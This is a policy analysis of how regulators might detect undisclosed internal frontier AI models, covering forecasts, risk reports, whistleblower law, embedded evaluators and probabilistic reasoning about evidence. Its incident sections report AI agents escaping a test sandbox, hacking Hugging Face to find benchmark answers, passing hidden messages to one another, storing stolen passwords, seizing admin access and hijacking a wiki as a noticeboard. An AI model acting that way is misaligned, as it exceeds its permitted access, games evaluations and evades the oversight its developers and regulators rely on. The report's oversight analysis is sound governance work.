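If the AI Office treated missed forecasts as grounds for suspicion, companies could easily protect themselves by giving wider ranges. Suppose one company gives a range of 6 to 18 months for its next tier, and another gives 3 to 60. If neither has disclosed a model after 20 months, only the first has missed its forecast. That company would attract suspicion even though its forecast was more useful, and its lawyers would probably suggest a wider range at the next update.

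The Code gives companies ample scope to do this. It sets no maximum width for a range, and it allows companies to rely on shared estimates, which would make their dates look alike and hide what each company knows. Companies could also define their tiers more loosely, so that nobody could show a model had crossed one. The duty to give justifications limits these tactics but does not prevent them, because a company can honestly describe a great deal of real uncertainty.

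Nobody has shown that forecasts under the Code have become vaguer, and the AI Office, which could compare successive versions, must keep them confidential. The nearest evidence is a warning from METR, cited by Charnock and colleagues, that companies might examine their own practices less closely if they had to publish unfavourable findings. It is reasonable to expect a similar incentive to make forecasts vaguer, particularly if a company thought a precise one could lead to an investigation.

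This would be a loss, because the main purpose of the forecasts in METR's sample framework is to have safeguards ready in time, and a company that writes "3 to 60 months" for a regulator may end up planning on that basis too. The Code reduces the pressure by treating statements about future developments as subject to change. The AI Office could reduce it further by routinely asking every signatory, at each update, whether any model it has trained, released or not, has passed the tier. A company could then give an honest range without being singled out. It would also have to answer the question truthfully, refuse to answer or lie, however vague its forecast was.

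### Anthropic's rule on internal models

Anthropic's risk reports are more useful than forecasts for finding an internal model, because Anthropic has published a rule about which internal models the reports must cover. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, a report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers an internally deployed model if Anthropic has decided that the model's risks from automated research, or from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, could "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

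Reports come out every three to six months and describe the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. thezvi notes that the August report's coverage date was 15 July and thinks this is a long delay at the current pace of progress. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has already publicly analysed.

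If Anthropic has followed its policy and a risk report mentions no stronger internal model, then on the report's coverage date the company either had no such model in internal use or had not judged any to be significantly riskier. Few other published documents let outsiders draw even this limited conclusion from a model's absence.

Several kinds of model can still go unreported. The rule does not cover a model that Anthropic has trained but not deployed. It also does not cover a model whose only new danger is that it could help make biological weapons, because the test for internal models does not include that risk. The 30-day period begins when the company decides about the risk, which may be long after staff start using the model. For example, if staff had started using a new model on 20 July 2026, five days after the coverage date, the August report would not have had to mention it. If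 Anthropic had decided on 1 September that the model was significantly riskier, it would have had until 1 October to publish an analysis. If it had decided that the model was only slightly riskier, it could have left the model out of every report until its release.

Anthropic may include models in a risk report voluntarily, so the chapters on Model 2 don't prove that the company considered Model 2 significantly riskier than Mythos 5.

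Outsiders also have few ways to check that Anthropic has applied the rule correctly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting. The policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review in other cases, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report.

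### Reporting to California and New York

Kodama and Chen explain that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or begun to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

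Internal use triggers the duty, so it can apply to a model that the company never plans to sell. But the company summarises its own risk assessments, and as Charnock and colleagues point out, the law doesn't specify what information about internal deployments the company has to disclose. It could describe "our internal coding models" as a group without telling California how many there are or how they compare with public ones.

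SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use. A company that breaks its framework, fails to send a summary or makes certain false statements can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's rule on internal models may not be enforceable under SB 53, because Anthropic describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

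New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. It will require more detailed safety frameworks than SB 53 and give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California normally allows 15 days. It will also require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Like the Californian summaries, these cover risks and need not list models, so they will probably have the same weakness as a way to detect an internal model.

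### What a fuller disclosure would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance that companies should answer. The questions also cover models on sale, but many of the answers would help reveal an unreleased one. Companies would explain how their internal models relate to their public ones, for example whether one is distilled from the other, and how much their abilities differ. They would give scores on public tests of AI research and software engineering. They would report what share of their internal serving work runs on these models, averaged over a month.

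The last figure would help with compute accounting, where internal serving is one of the largest unknowns. An analyst who also knew total internal serving could subtract it from a company's overall compute. Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not want to publish this information, partly because competitors who saw a shift towards internal research might speed up their own. They suggest that companies publish high-level summaries and give the details to regulators, including the AI Office, or to trusted outside evaluators. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

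Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company had at one time and how long each had been running, but left these questions out of their proposal as lower priorities. Their reasons make sense for assessing risk, since what a model does and who supervises it matter more than the number of models. A regulator looking for an undisclosed model, however, would benefit most from a simple inventory. If companies will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would ask which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones in ability, what safeguards the internal models have, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the question about ability would do much to expose an unknown model.

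Charnock and colleagues accept that regulators would find the answers hard to verify, but argue that companies would have little incentive to mislead because their statements would form a written record that could later be used against them. The argument is more convincing for false statements than for omissions. A company that understates a model's abilities creates a document that a later release or leak may contradict. If it leaves the model out and nobody has asked for a complete list, it can later say that it did not think the model was important enough to include.

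### Which documents reach the AI Office

Besides the framework, the AI Office receives the Code's report on each marketed model. The report must describe how staff have used that model, including to develop other models, but the requirement does not mention the models that helped to build the marketed one. An internal model that wrote most of a new product's training data might therefore not appear in the product's report.

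| Document | What it covers on internal models | How often | Can the AI Office see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under the Code | Forecasts for the next risk tier; planned safeguards | At each update, with an assessment at least every 12 months | Yes, unredacted |
| Model report under the Code | How staff have used the model that the company is placing on the market | When the company places a model on the market | Yes |
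| Anthropic's risk reports | Internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than earlier ones | Every 3–6 months, with updates in between | The public version |
| SB 53 summaries | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or on the company's own schedule | Not automatically; they go to California |
| RAISE Act summaries | Risks from internal use | Quarterly, from 2027 | Not automatically; they go to New York |
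| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models | Every 90 days, or after a significant change | Yes, if companies adopted it in full |

The AI Office therefore receives forecasts about models that a company may build, while California receives summaries of the risks from models that the company is already using. Either regulator would learn more if it could read both. If a company moved a forecast forward in the same quarter that its summary described a new risk from internal use, it would be much harder to attribute the change in the forecast to a public survey or a change of definition. The AI Office might not need California's cooperation to compare the documents, because it could ask the companies for their Californian summaries.

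## What staff, incidents and published results reveal

Staff who work with an internal model can reveal that it exists. Companies also reveal such models themselves, sometimes after an accident or to take credit for a discovery. This evidence can be far more specific than a chip count or a forecast, because whoever reveals the model can name it and describe what it does. But the evidence is irregular, because it depends on somebody deciding to talk or something going wrong.

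### How much staff evidence is worth

A documented report to the regulator is the strongest evidence staff can provide. If an employee sends the AI Office a training log or an internal announcement, the office can check it and ask how much compute the training run used, when it ended and where the people with access work. Those facts largely decide whether the company had to notify the Commission. The employee might be mistaken or have a grudge, but a false story is hard to keep consistent through several rounds of technical questions.

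An account given to the press is weaker evidence, mainly because the regulator cannot question the source. Mills had so many sources that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are probably real. But a model described as "far more powerful" than the public ones could be a new model trained with ten times the compute, or an old one with better post-training. Journalists also leave out details that would identify their sources, and when a source works in a small research team, those may be the details a regulator most needs.

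Public remarks by staff are weaker evidence still. Employees often own shares in the company, want to attract recruits and are excited about their work, so they hint at great things whether or not the company has an unusual model, and the hint may concern a product due next month. Some remarks don't reflect inside knowledge. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, employees of OpenAI and its competitors were among those asking questions about it online. Specific remarks, such as a researcher's mention of running an experiment on a model with an unfamiliar name, reveal more than predictions that the world will soon change.

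Job advertisements are the weakest evidence. Every frontier company needs people to run training clusters, serve models to its own staff and monitor its AI agents, so it would place much the same advertisements if its next model were an ordinary product. Companies also often advertise these jobs months before the work begins.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office has had a channel for confidential reports since late November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, anyone "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it. This includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Each person gets a secure inbox, where they can answer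 the AI Office's follow-up questions without giving a name.

The inbox is valuable in such cases because a first report may contain little more than a codename. The office would need to find out whether the name refers to a separately pretrained model, a variant of a public one or a product awaiting release, since each would have different legal consequences.

The office's other channels would help much less. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Businesses that build AI systems on another company's model can complain about those duties, but they have to sign the form, and they would rarely know about a model their supplier doesn't sell.

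The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used the tool to describe an internal model. The office also has few people to follow up on reports. At the end of July it had 145 staff, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A report with documents would save those staff a great deal of work, but many vague reports would use up their time.

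### Legal protection for staff

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive forbids employers to retaliate against people who report breaches of the laws it covers. It has covered the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). For the first eight months after the Commission launched its whistleblower tool, staff could therefore use it to report breaches but did not have this protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported the Commission's warning that the law would not yet protect someone who broke a non-disclosure agreement.

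The directive protects people who report breaches, but it is disputed whether a company breaches the AI Act by not telling the AI Office about an internal model. This should not matter much to an employee who reports in good faith, because the directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within its scope, and it defines breaches to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The directive applies through member states' national laws, so an engineer in Dublin would rely on Irish law.

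Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the main protection for whistleblowers is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it strong. The section bars employers from retaliating against staff who report a violation of federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. However, it does not protect staff who report something dangerous but legal.

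SB 53 was meant to narrow that gap. The Institute for Law & AI analysed it while it was still a bill and thought its test hard to meet. An employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the information concerned a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing a billion dollars of damage, through one of four kinds of harm. The bill would also have protected reports that the company had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. The enacted law lowered the figure to 50 people and also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53. However, it covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it would not cover most of the engineers who might use an internal model every day.

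The second ground is more useful for an undisclosed internal model. If a company assessed a powerful internal model but deliberately left it out of the risk summaries it sends to California, a member of its safety team could report a suspected violation without having to show that the model might cause a catastrophe.

### An American employee who reports to Brussels

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco sends the AI Office the training compute and test scores of their employer's undisclosed model. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report violations of American law, which does not include the AI Act. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a foreign regulator. If the same facts also showed a violation of SB 53, the engineer could argue that the AI Office is a "government agency"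 under the Labor Code, but a Californian court might not agree.

The engineer could also face a claim for disclosing trade secrets, which can include a model's design and training methods. A 2016 US law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but only if they tell a federal, state or local official or an attorney, so it does not cover telling an official in Brussels. Consulting an American lawyer first would be safe, though the lawyer might well advise reporting to California instead.

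Non-disclosure agreements add to the risk. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between a lifelong ban on criticising the company and losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that American law still generally lets companies write broad agreements. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will.

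An American who reports to Brussels therefore relies mostly on anonymity, which protects them least when few people know the secret. OpenAI wrote in its account of the Hugging Face breach that only a small number of its staff used the model chiefly responsible. If one of them had described the model to the AI Office and the office had then asked OpenAI about it, the company would have had a short list of suspects. The office could avoid revealing that a report prompted its question by asking every provider the same thing.

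Reporting to California would be safer for the engineer, but the state might not pass the information on. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the Union under suitable agreements, but it cannot require an American state to send any.

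### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders a much closer view of their work. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its findings, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

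METR's staff work for a nonprofit that has access because Anthropic agreed to it. If they came across a model that the AI Office didn't know about, they would have no general duty to tell the office. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but those examiners work for the authority that supervises the bank and tell it what they find.

It is less clear whether evaluators would be free to tell the AI Office about such a model. A right to publish doesn't necessarily include a right to pass on confidential details in private, and a company would naturally regard the existence of an unannounced model as confidential. Evaluators might be able to use the office's whistleblower tool, which is open to contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider. But the company would have only a few people to suspect, and an evaluator that broke a confidence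 could lose access at every company it works with. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect them, because it covers the developer's own employees. The simplest solution would be a contract that lets evaluators answer a regulator's questions about which models exist.

Evaluators have known about unannounced models before. METR saw four companies' internal models in its pilot assessment and published its findings, but regulators did not learn about each new model through it. The companies would have been less willing to take part if they had expected METR to report every model it saw.

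The scope of an assessment can also leave a model out. OpenAI asked METR and the safety group Redwood Research to review the Hugging Face breach, and they produced a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded an incident on 19 July, when another internal-only model obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. The public learned about that model from OpenAI.

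An evaluator's published report could still be good evidence that a company has no secret model. If six people with employee-like access searched for stronger models and reported that there were none, their claim would be much more credible than the company's own. But the evaluators would need to have done that search, and the company would need to leave their finding unredacted.

### How the Hugging Face breach exposed an internal model

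In July 2026, a break-in led OpenAI to reveal a model that it had not planned to mention. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models on ExploitGym, a set of problems that require finding and exploiting software flaws. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

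Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs long before. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training had been leaving each other messages in the package service since 12 May. An internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access later that month. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.

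Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, when its security software, which uses AI to sort through alerts, flagged it. The company then used another model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company could not tell which model the agents ran on, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. It did not mention the possibility of an unreleased model at a leading laboratory.

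OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. An alert the day before had led it to an outside account where the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face passwords. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public could know about the internal model |
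|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | AI agents were responsible, but the model is unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it | One was "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 28 July | OpenAI updates the announcement | It was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release |
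| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | It had the "broadest confirmed role" and was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol |

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the model "pre-release", which most readers would take to mean that a launch was coming. A week later, OpenAI said there would be no release. A regulator who relied on the first description might have expected a notification before the model went on sale in Europe, and might have waited for it.

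By the end of August, OpenAI had disclosed that it trained the model to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents. It also disclosed that it had shut down all use of the model's family by 23 July, except for one version it found six days later, and had stopped further training on 25 July. The report also revealed the second internal-only model, which belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, but had different post-training.

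A model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol would almost certainly have passed the EU's compute threshold. But OpenAI may not have had to notify the Commission about it separately, because the model might have shared a pretraining run with a released model, or might have been used only by staff in the United States.

### What the AI Office knew, and when

On 23 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the breach, but gave no details (Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Eight days later, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their recent incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced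 it on 21 July, so if the officials were right, the Commission knew at most about a day before the public.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the office knew about the model before the breach. OpenAI had time to tell the office, since it had been training the model in May and June. The office may have first learned of the model from the message that reported the attack.

OpenAI may have had a duty to report the incident even if it had no duty to disclose the model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice allows five days for a cybersecurity breach. But TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German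 wiki* points out that these duties apply once a provider has placed a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part in the attack, so the case for a duty to report is stronger than if an unreleased model had acted alone. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

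American state laws may not have required a report either. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident, which has four categories. According to Arnold and Llerena, three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They think the breach arguably meets the first two conditions, but that the third would be hard to establish.

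The breach therefore gives less reason than it first seems to for expecting outsiders to detect an undisclosed model. Hugging Face had unusually good security and still could not identify the model. The traces in its logs might eventually have led investigators to OpenAI, but the investigators would probably have blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, which was capable of such attacks and was involved in this one. The public knows about the other model because OpenAI chose to describe it.

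A second case that came to light in September exposed OpenAI agents without identifying the model behind them. Four researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had taken over DseWiki, a neglected German website for software developers, and used it as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and sent the Commission a report, though Regnier would not say when it arrived. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether an unreleased model was responsible. The edits were publicly readable for months, and TNW notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered them.

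### Results credited to unreleased models

Companies sometimes reveal an internal model because it has done something impressive. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Computer scientists had widely assumed that, in the worst case, solving it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The running time of Anthropic's algorithm grows more slowly than any exponential, which refutes that assumption. The company credited the central idea to an internal Claude model, which found it on 16 October without human input.

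This is excellent evidence that the model existed, and it gives a date by which Anthropic had it working, but it leaves most of a regulator's questions unanswered. "An internal Claude model" could mean Model 2, an early version of a product or something that Anthropic has never described. A proof also contains no information about how much compute was used to train the model or where Anthropic's staff were using it.

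The evidence depends entirely on the credit line. Computers and mathematicians can check that an algorithm works, but this doesn't show who found it. Anthropic could have published it under its researchers' names, credited a public model, or left it unpublished. OpenAI released its own refutation of the same assumption on 26 October, so nobody would have noticed a gap in the literature if Anthropic had published nothing.

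If a company publishes a surprising result without explaining how it got it, an outsider can test whether the company's public models solve the same problem. Failure would suggest that the company used something better, but it might instead have run a public model for thousands of times longer than any outsider could afford, or had expert mathematicians guide it. Success would also prove little, because a model with internet access can look up the published answer.

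Mathematics also suits this kind of announcement unusually well, because a proof is easy to check, wins the company admiration and seldom gives competitors a product. A company whose internal model had found a cheaper way to train models would have good reason to keep both the method and the model secret. The announcements therefore reveal least about AI research that speeds up AI development, the work that most concerns regulators.

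### Companies that these signals miss

Nearly all the examples so far come from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this is poor evidence that they have more internal models than Google, Meta or the Chinese laboratories. Anthropic publishes long risk reports and credits its unreleased models with proving theorems, and OpenAI had a break-in that another company made public. A laboratory with loyal staff, secure test environments and no interest in publicity could have an equally powerful model without producing any of these signals.

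Whether staff report an undisclosed model depends partly on factors that have little to do with how secretive the company wants to be, such as where they work and how many of them know about the model. An employee in Dublin has clear legal protection for a report to the AI Office, one in San Francisco has much less, and one in Beijing may have none of practical use. A coding model that thousands of engineers use every day has thousands of potential whistleblowers. A prototype that a small team uses for AI research has very few, though it may be the more worrying model.

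A company that contains its models properly will have fewer accidents, as regulators want, but outsiders will also have fewer chances to learn what models it has. Poor monitoring can also hide a model. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended, and a company with worse records might never have made the connection.

The AI Office's response could make this bias worse. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't. If the AI Office investigates and fines OpenAI because of its detailed account of its research prototype, but doesn't contact a competitor with a similar model, other companies will learn to describe incidents in less detail. Routinely questioning every provider would reduce that incentive, as it would with forecasts.

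Comparing a company with its own past avoids part of the problem, because the office is less likely to mistake a habitually quiet company for one with nothing to disclose. If a company that has regularly credited internal models with new results suddenly stops, or if its researchers stop discussing work they used to talk about freely, the office has reason to ask why. The explanation may be mundane, such as a new communications policy.

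## How much the signals prove together

A regulator who suspects an undisclosed model will usually have several weak signals, some pointing towards a hidden model and some away from one. Probability theory has a simple rule for combining them, but it needs numbers that nobody has measured, so its main use is to show which assumptions a suspicion depends on.

### Updating a probability

The regulator starts with a probability that the model exists and adjusts it for each piece of evidence. The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio:

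likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if there is a hidden model ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none

A ratio above 1 makes the hidden model more probable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less probable. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability, however suggestive it looks. Job advertisements have a ratio close to 1, so they change it very little.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60 per cent is the same as odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

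odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1.5 give 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 per cent again.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company forecast a 60 per cent chance that it would have a model above its highest risk tier by now. It has disclosed no such model. If it had one, there is a 70 per cent chance that it would have disclosed it by now.

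Imagine 100 companies in this position, all with accurate forecasts. Sixty have the model, and 42 of those have disclosed it. Of the 58 companies that have disclosed nothing, 18 have an undisclosed model and 40 have no model. The chance that a silent company has an undisclosed model is therefore 18 ÷ 58, or about 31 per cent.

The company's silence lowers the probability that the model exists from 60 to 31 per cent, because a company that had the model would probably have disclosed it. The missed forecast looks suspicious because of the forecast itself, not because of the silence.

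An odd compute residual with a likelihood ratio of 2 would then raise the odds from 0.45 (18 to 40) to 0.9, and the probability to about 47 per cent. An alarm would have about that ratio if the hidden run had used 10²⁶ FLOP, given the large errors in compute estimates. If one hidden model in five leads to a credible staff report, and one innocent company in fifty is the subject of a false one, such a report has a ratio of 10. It would raise the odds to 9, and the probability to 90 per cent.

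The staff report contributes most to the probability that the company has an undisclosed internal model. That probability would still be 82 per cent without the unexplained gap in the company's computing, but slightly below 50 per cent if the regulator had only that gap and the missed forecast.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

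| Assumption changed | After silence | With compute residual | With staff report as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 47% | 90% |
| Forecast of 30% instead of 60% | 11% | 20% | 72% |
| Forecast of 90% | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| 30% chance of disclosure instead of 70% | 51% | 68% | 95% |
| 95% chance of disclosure | 7% | 13% | 60% |
| Compute ratio of 1.1 instead of 2 | 31% | 33% | 83% |
| Staff report ratio of 3 instead of 10 | 31% | 47% | 73% |

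If the forecast is 30 per cent, the chance of disclosure 95 per cent, the compute ratio 1.1 and the staff ratio 3, the final probability is 7 per cent. A regulator could defend those values almost as easily as the ones that gave 90 per cent.

The chance of disclosure is especially hard to judge, because it depends on how a company behaves when disclosure is inconvenient. thezvi expects that a frontier company whose model technically crossed a risk threshold but seemed harmless would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. A regulator who agrees should lower their estimate of the chance of disclosure and find silence less reassuring.

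The starting probability depends on what the regulator suspects. Anthropic routinely trains models it does not intend to release, as Axios reported, so the probability that it has some unannounced model at any time is close to 100 per cent. Further evidence can add almost nothing. The regulator needs to ask a narrower question, such as whether the company has a model above its highest risk tier, or one much more capable than anything it sells.

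### When signals share a source

The regulator can multiply the ratios only if the signals are independent both if the model exists and if it doesn't. Suppose that after the staff report, a newspaper publishes an article about the same model. If the regulator gives the article a ratio of 10 too, the odds rise from 9 to 90, and the probability to 99 per cent. But if the reporter's only source is the employee who wrote to the regulator, the article's ratio should be close to 1, because a mistaken employee would have told the reporter the same story. The probability should then stay near 90 per cent.

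Each new signal needs a ratio that takes the earlier signals into account. If an employee has already reported, the ratio for a news article is how much more probable the article is, given that report, if the model exists than if it doesn't. Often the regulator won't know who the reporter's source was, but it can look for details that appear in only one of the two accounts, such as a codename or the date when training ended, and try to confirm them separately.

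Signals from different sources can also have the same cause. A company preparing an ordinary product launch may buy chips, hire engineers, bring forward a forecast and strengthen its security in the same quarter, while its staff drop excited hints. Each of these signals is more probable if the company has an unreleased model than if it has none, so multiplying their ratios makes an unreleased model seem very probable. But the regulator may have proved only that a launch is coming, and the company may already have notified the AI Office of it. To test for a model that the company means to keep hidden, the regulator has to compare how probable each signal is under that explanation with how probable it is under a coming launch. Most of the ratios then fall to about 1 or below.

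The same problem affects missing signals. Suppose that half of all companies guard their secrets so well that a hidden model never produces any signal. At the other half, a hidden model has an 80 per cent chance of producing each of three signals, independently. Across all companies, a hidden model therefore produces each signal 40 per cent of the time. A regulator who treated the signals as independent would think that a hidden model had a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of producing none of them. The true figure is just over 50 per cent, because a hidden model at a secretive company never produces any of the three. Silence from staff, the press and the company's own publications is therefore much less reassuring than three independent negative results.

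### False suspicions across many companies

The example starts at 60 per cent because the company had forecast that it would probably have the model. For most companies in most months, a regulator has no such reason to start that high. If only one company in fifty has a hidden model of this kind, the same compute residual and staff report raise the probability from 2 to 29 per cent.

A regulator that watches many companies will also see false signals regularly. Checking ten companies every month means 120 checks a year. If none of the companies is hiding anything, a compute test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent will raise about six false alarms a year. If each company also has a 2 per cent chance each month of prompting a credible but false staff report, the regulator will see two or three such reports a year.

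If the signals were independent, requiring both in the same month would cut false suspicions to about one every eight years. But a real hidden model, with a 10 per cent chance of a compute alarm and a 20 per cent chance of a staff report each month, would produce both in only 2 per cent of months. The regulator would then have about a one in five chance of noticing it within a year.

Errors in compute estimates tend to recur, so all six alarms might be false alarms about the same innocent company. They would look like overwhelming evidence to anyone who treated them as independent tests.

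Searching through many kinds of evidence makes false suspicions even more common. An analyst who examines 20 unrelated signs at one company, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The analyst should decide what would count as abnormal before looking, and should consider the signs that looked normal as well as any that didn't.

### The 42 days before Claude Mythos Preview

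Claude Mythos Preview allows a partial test of the method because Anthropic later disclosed when internal use began. The first early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April.

| Date | Day | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Staff get access to an early version of the model | No |
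| 24 February | 0 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy takes effect | Yes |
| February, apparently the 24th | 0 | Anthropic publishes its first risk report under the new policy | Yes |
| 6 March | 10 | METR begins its official review of part of the risk report | METR was free to mention it |
| 26 March | 30 | Fortune reports a leaked draft announcement, and Anthropic confirms the model | Yes |
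| 31 March | 35 | Fortune reports that Anthropic has leaked the source code of its coding tool | Yes |
| 2 April | 37 | Version 3.1 of the scaling policy takes effect | Yes |
| 7 April | 42 | Anthropic announces the model | Yes |

The model was not strictly internal for all 42 days. Some outside customers were testing it by 26 March, and Anthropic said at the announcement that many of its partners had been using it for several weeks. The outside groups that tested it for dangerous abilities included government organisations, some of which may have been European. Anthropic may also have notified the AI Office in confidence. The case therefore shows what an outsider could have worked out from public evidence, which may be less than regulators knew.

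The most relevant public document, Anthropic's February risk report, suggested that the company had no internal model stronger than its public ones. Anthropic wrote that it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. An inventory on the last pages describes the internal models as serving narrow purposes and research, and states that "none currently have capabilities beyond that of Claude Opus 4.6", the company's best public model. A reader who trusted this would have become less suspicious on the day staff began using a much stronger model.

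The sentence may have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it. The inventory covers models the company was serving, so it would not have included a model still in training. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the report came out before or after staff got access that day. But Anthropic already had reason to expect a strong model, because early signs during training had prompted its 24-hour safety review.

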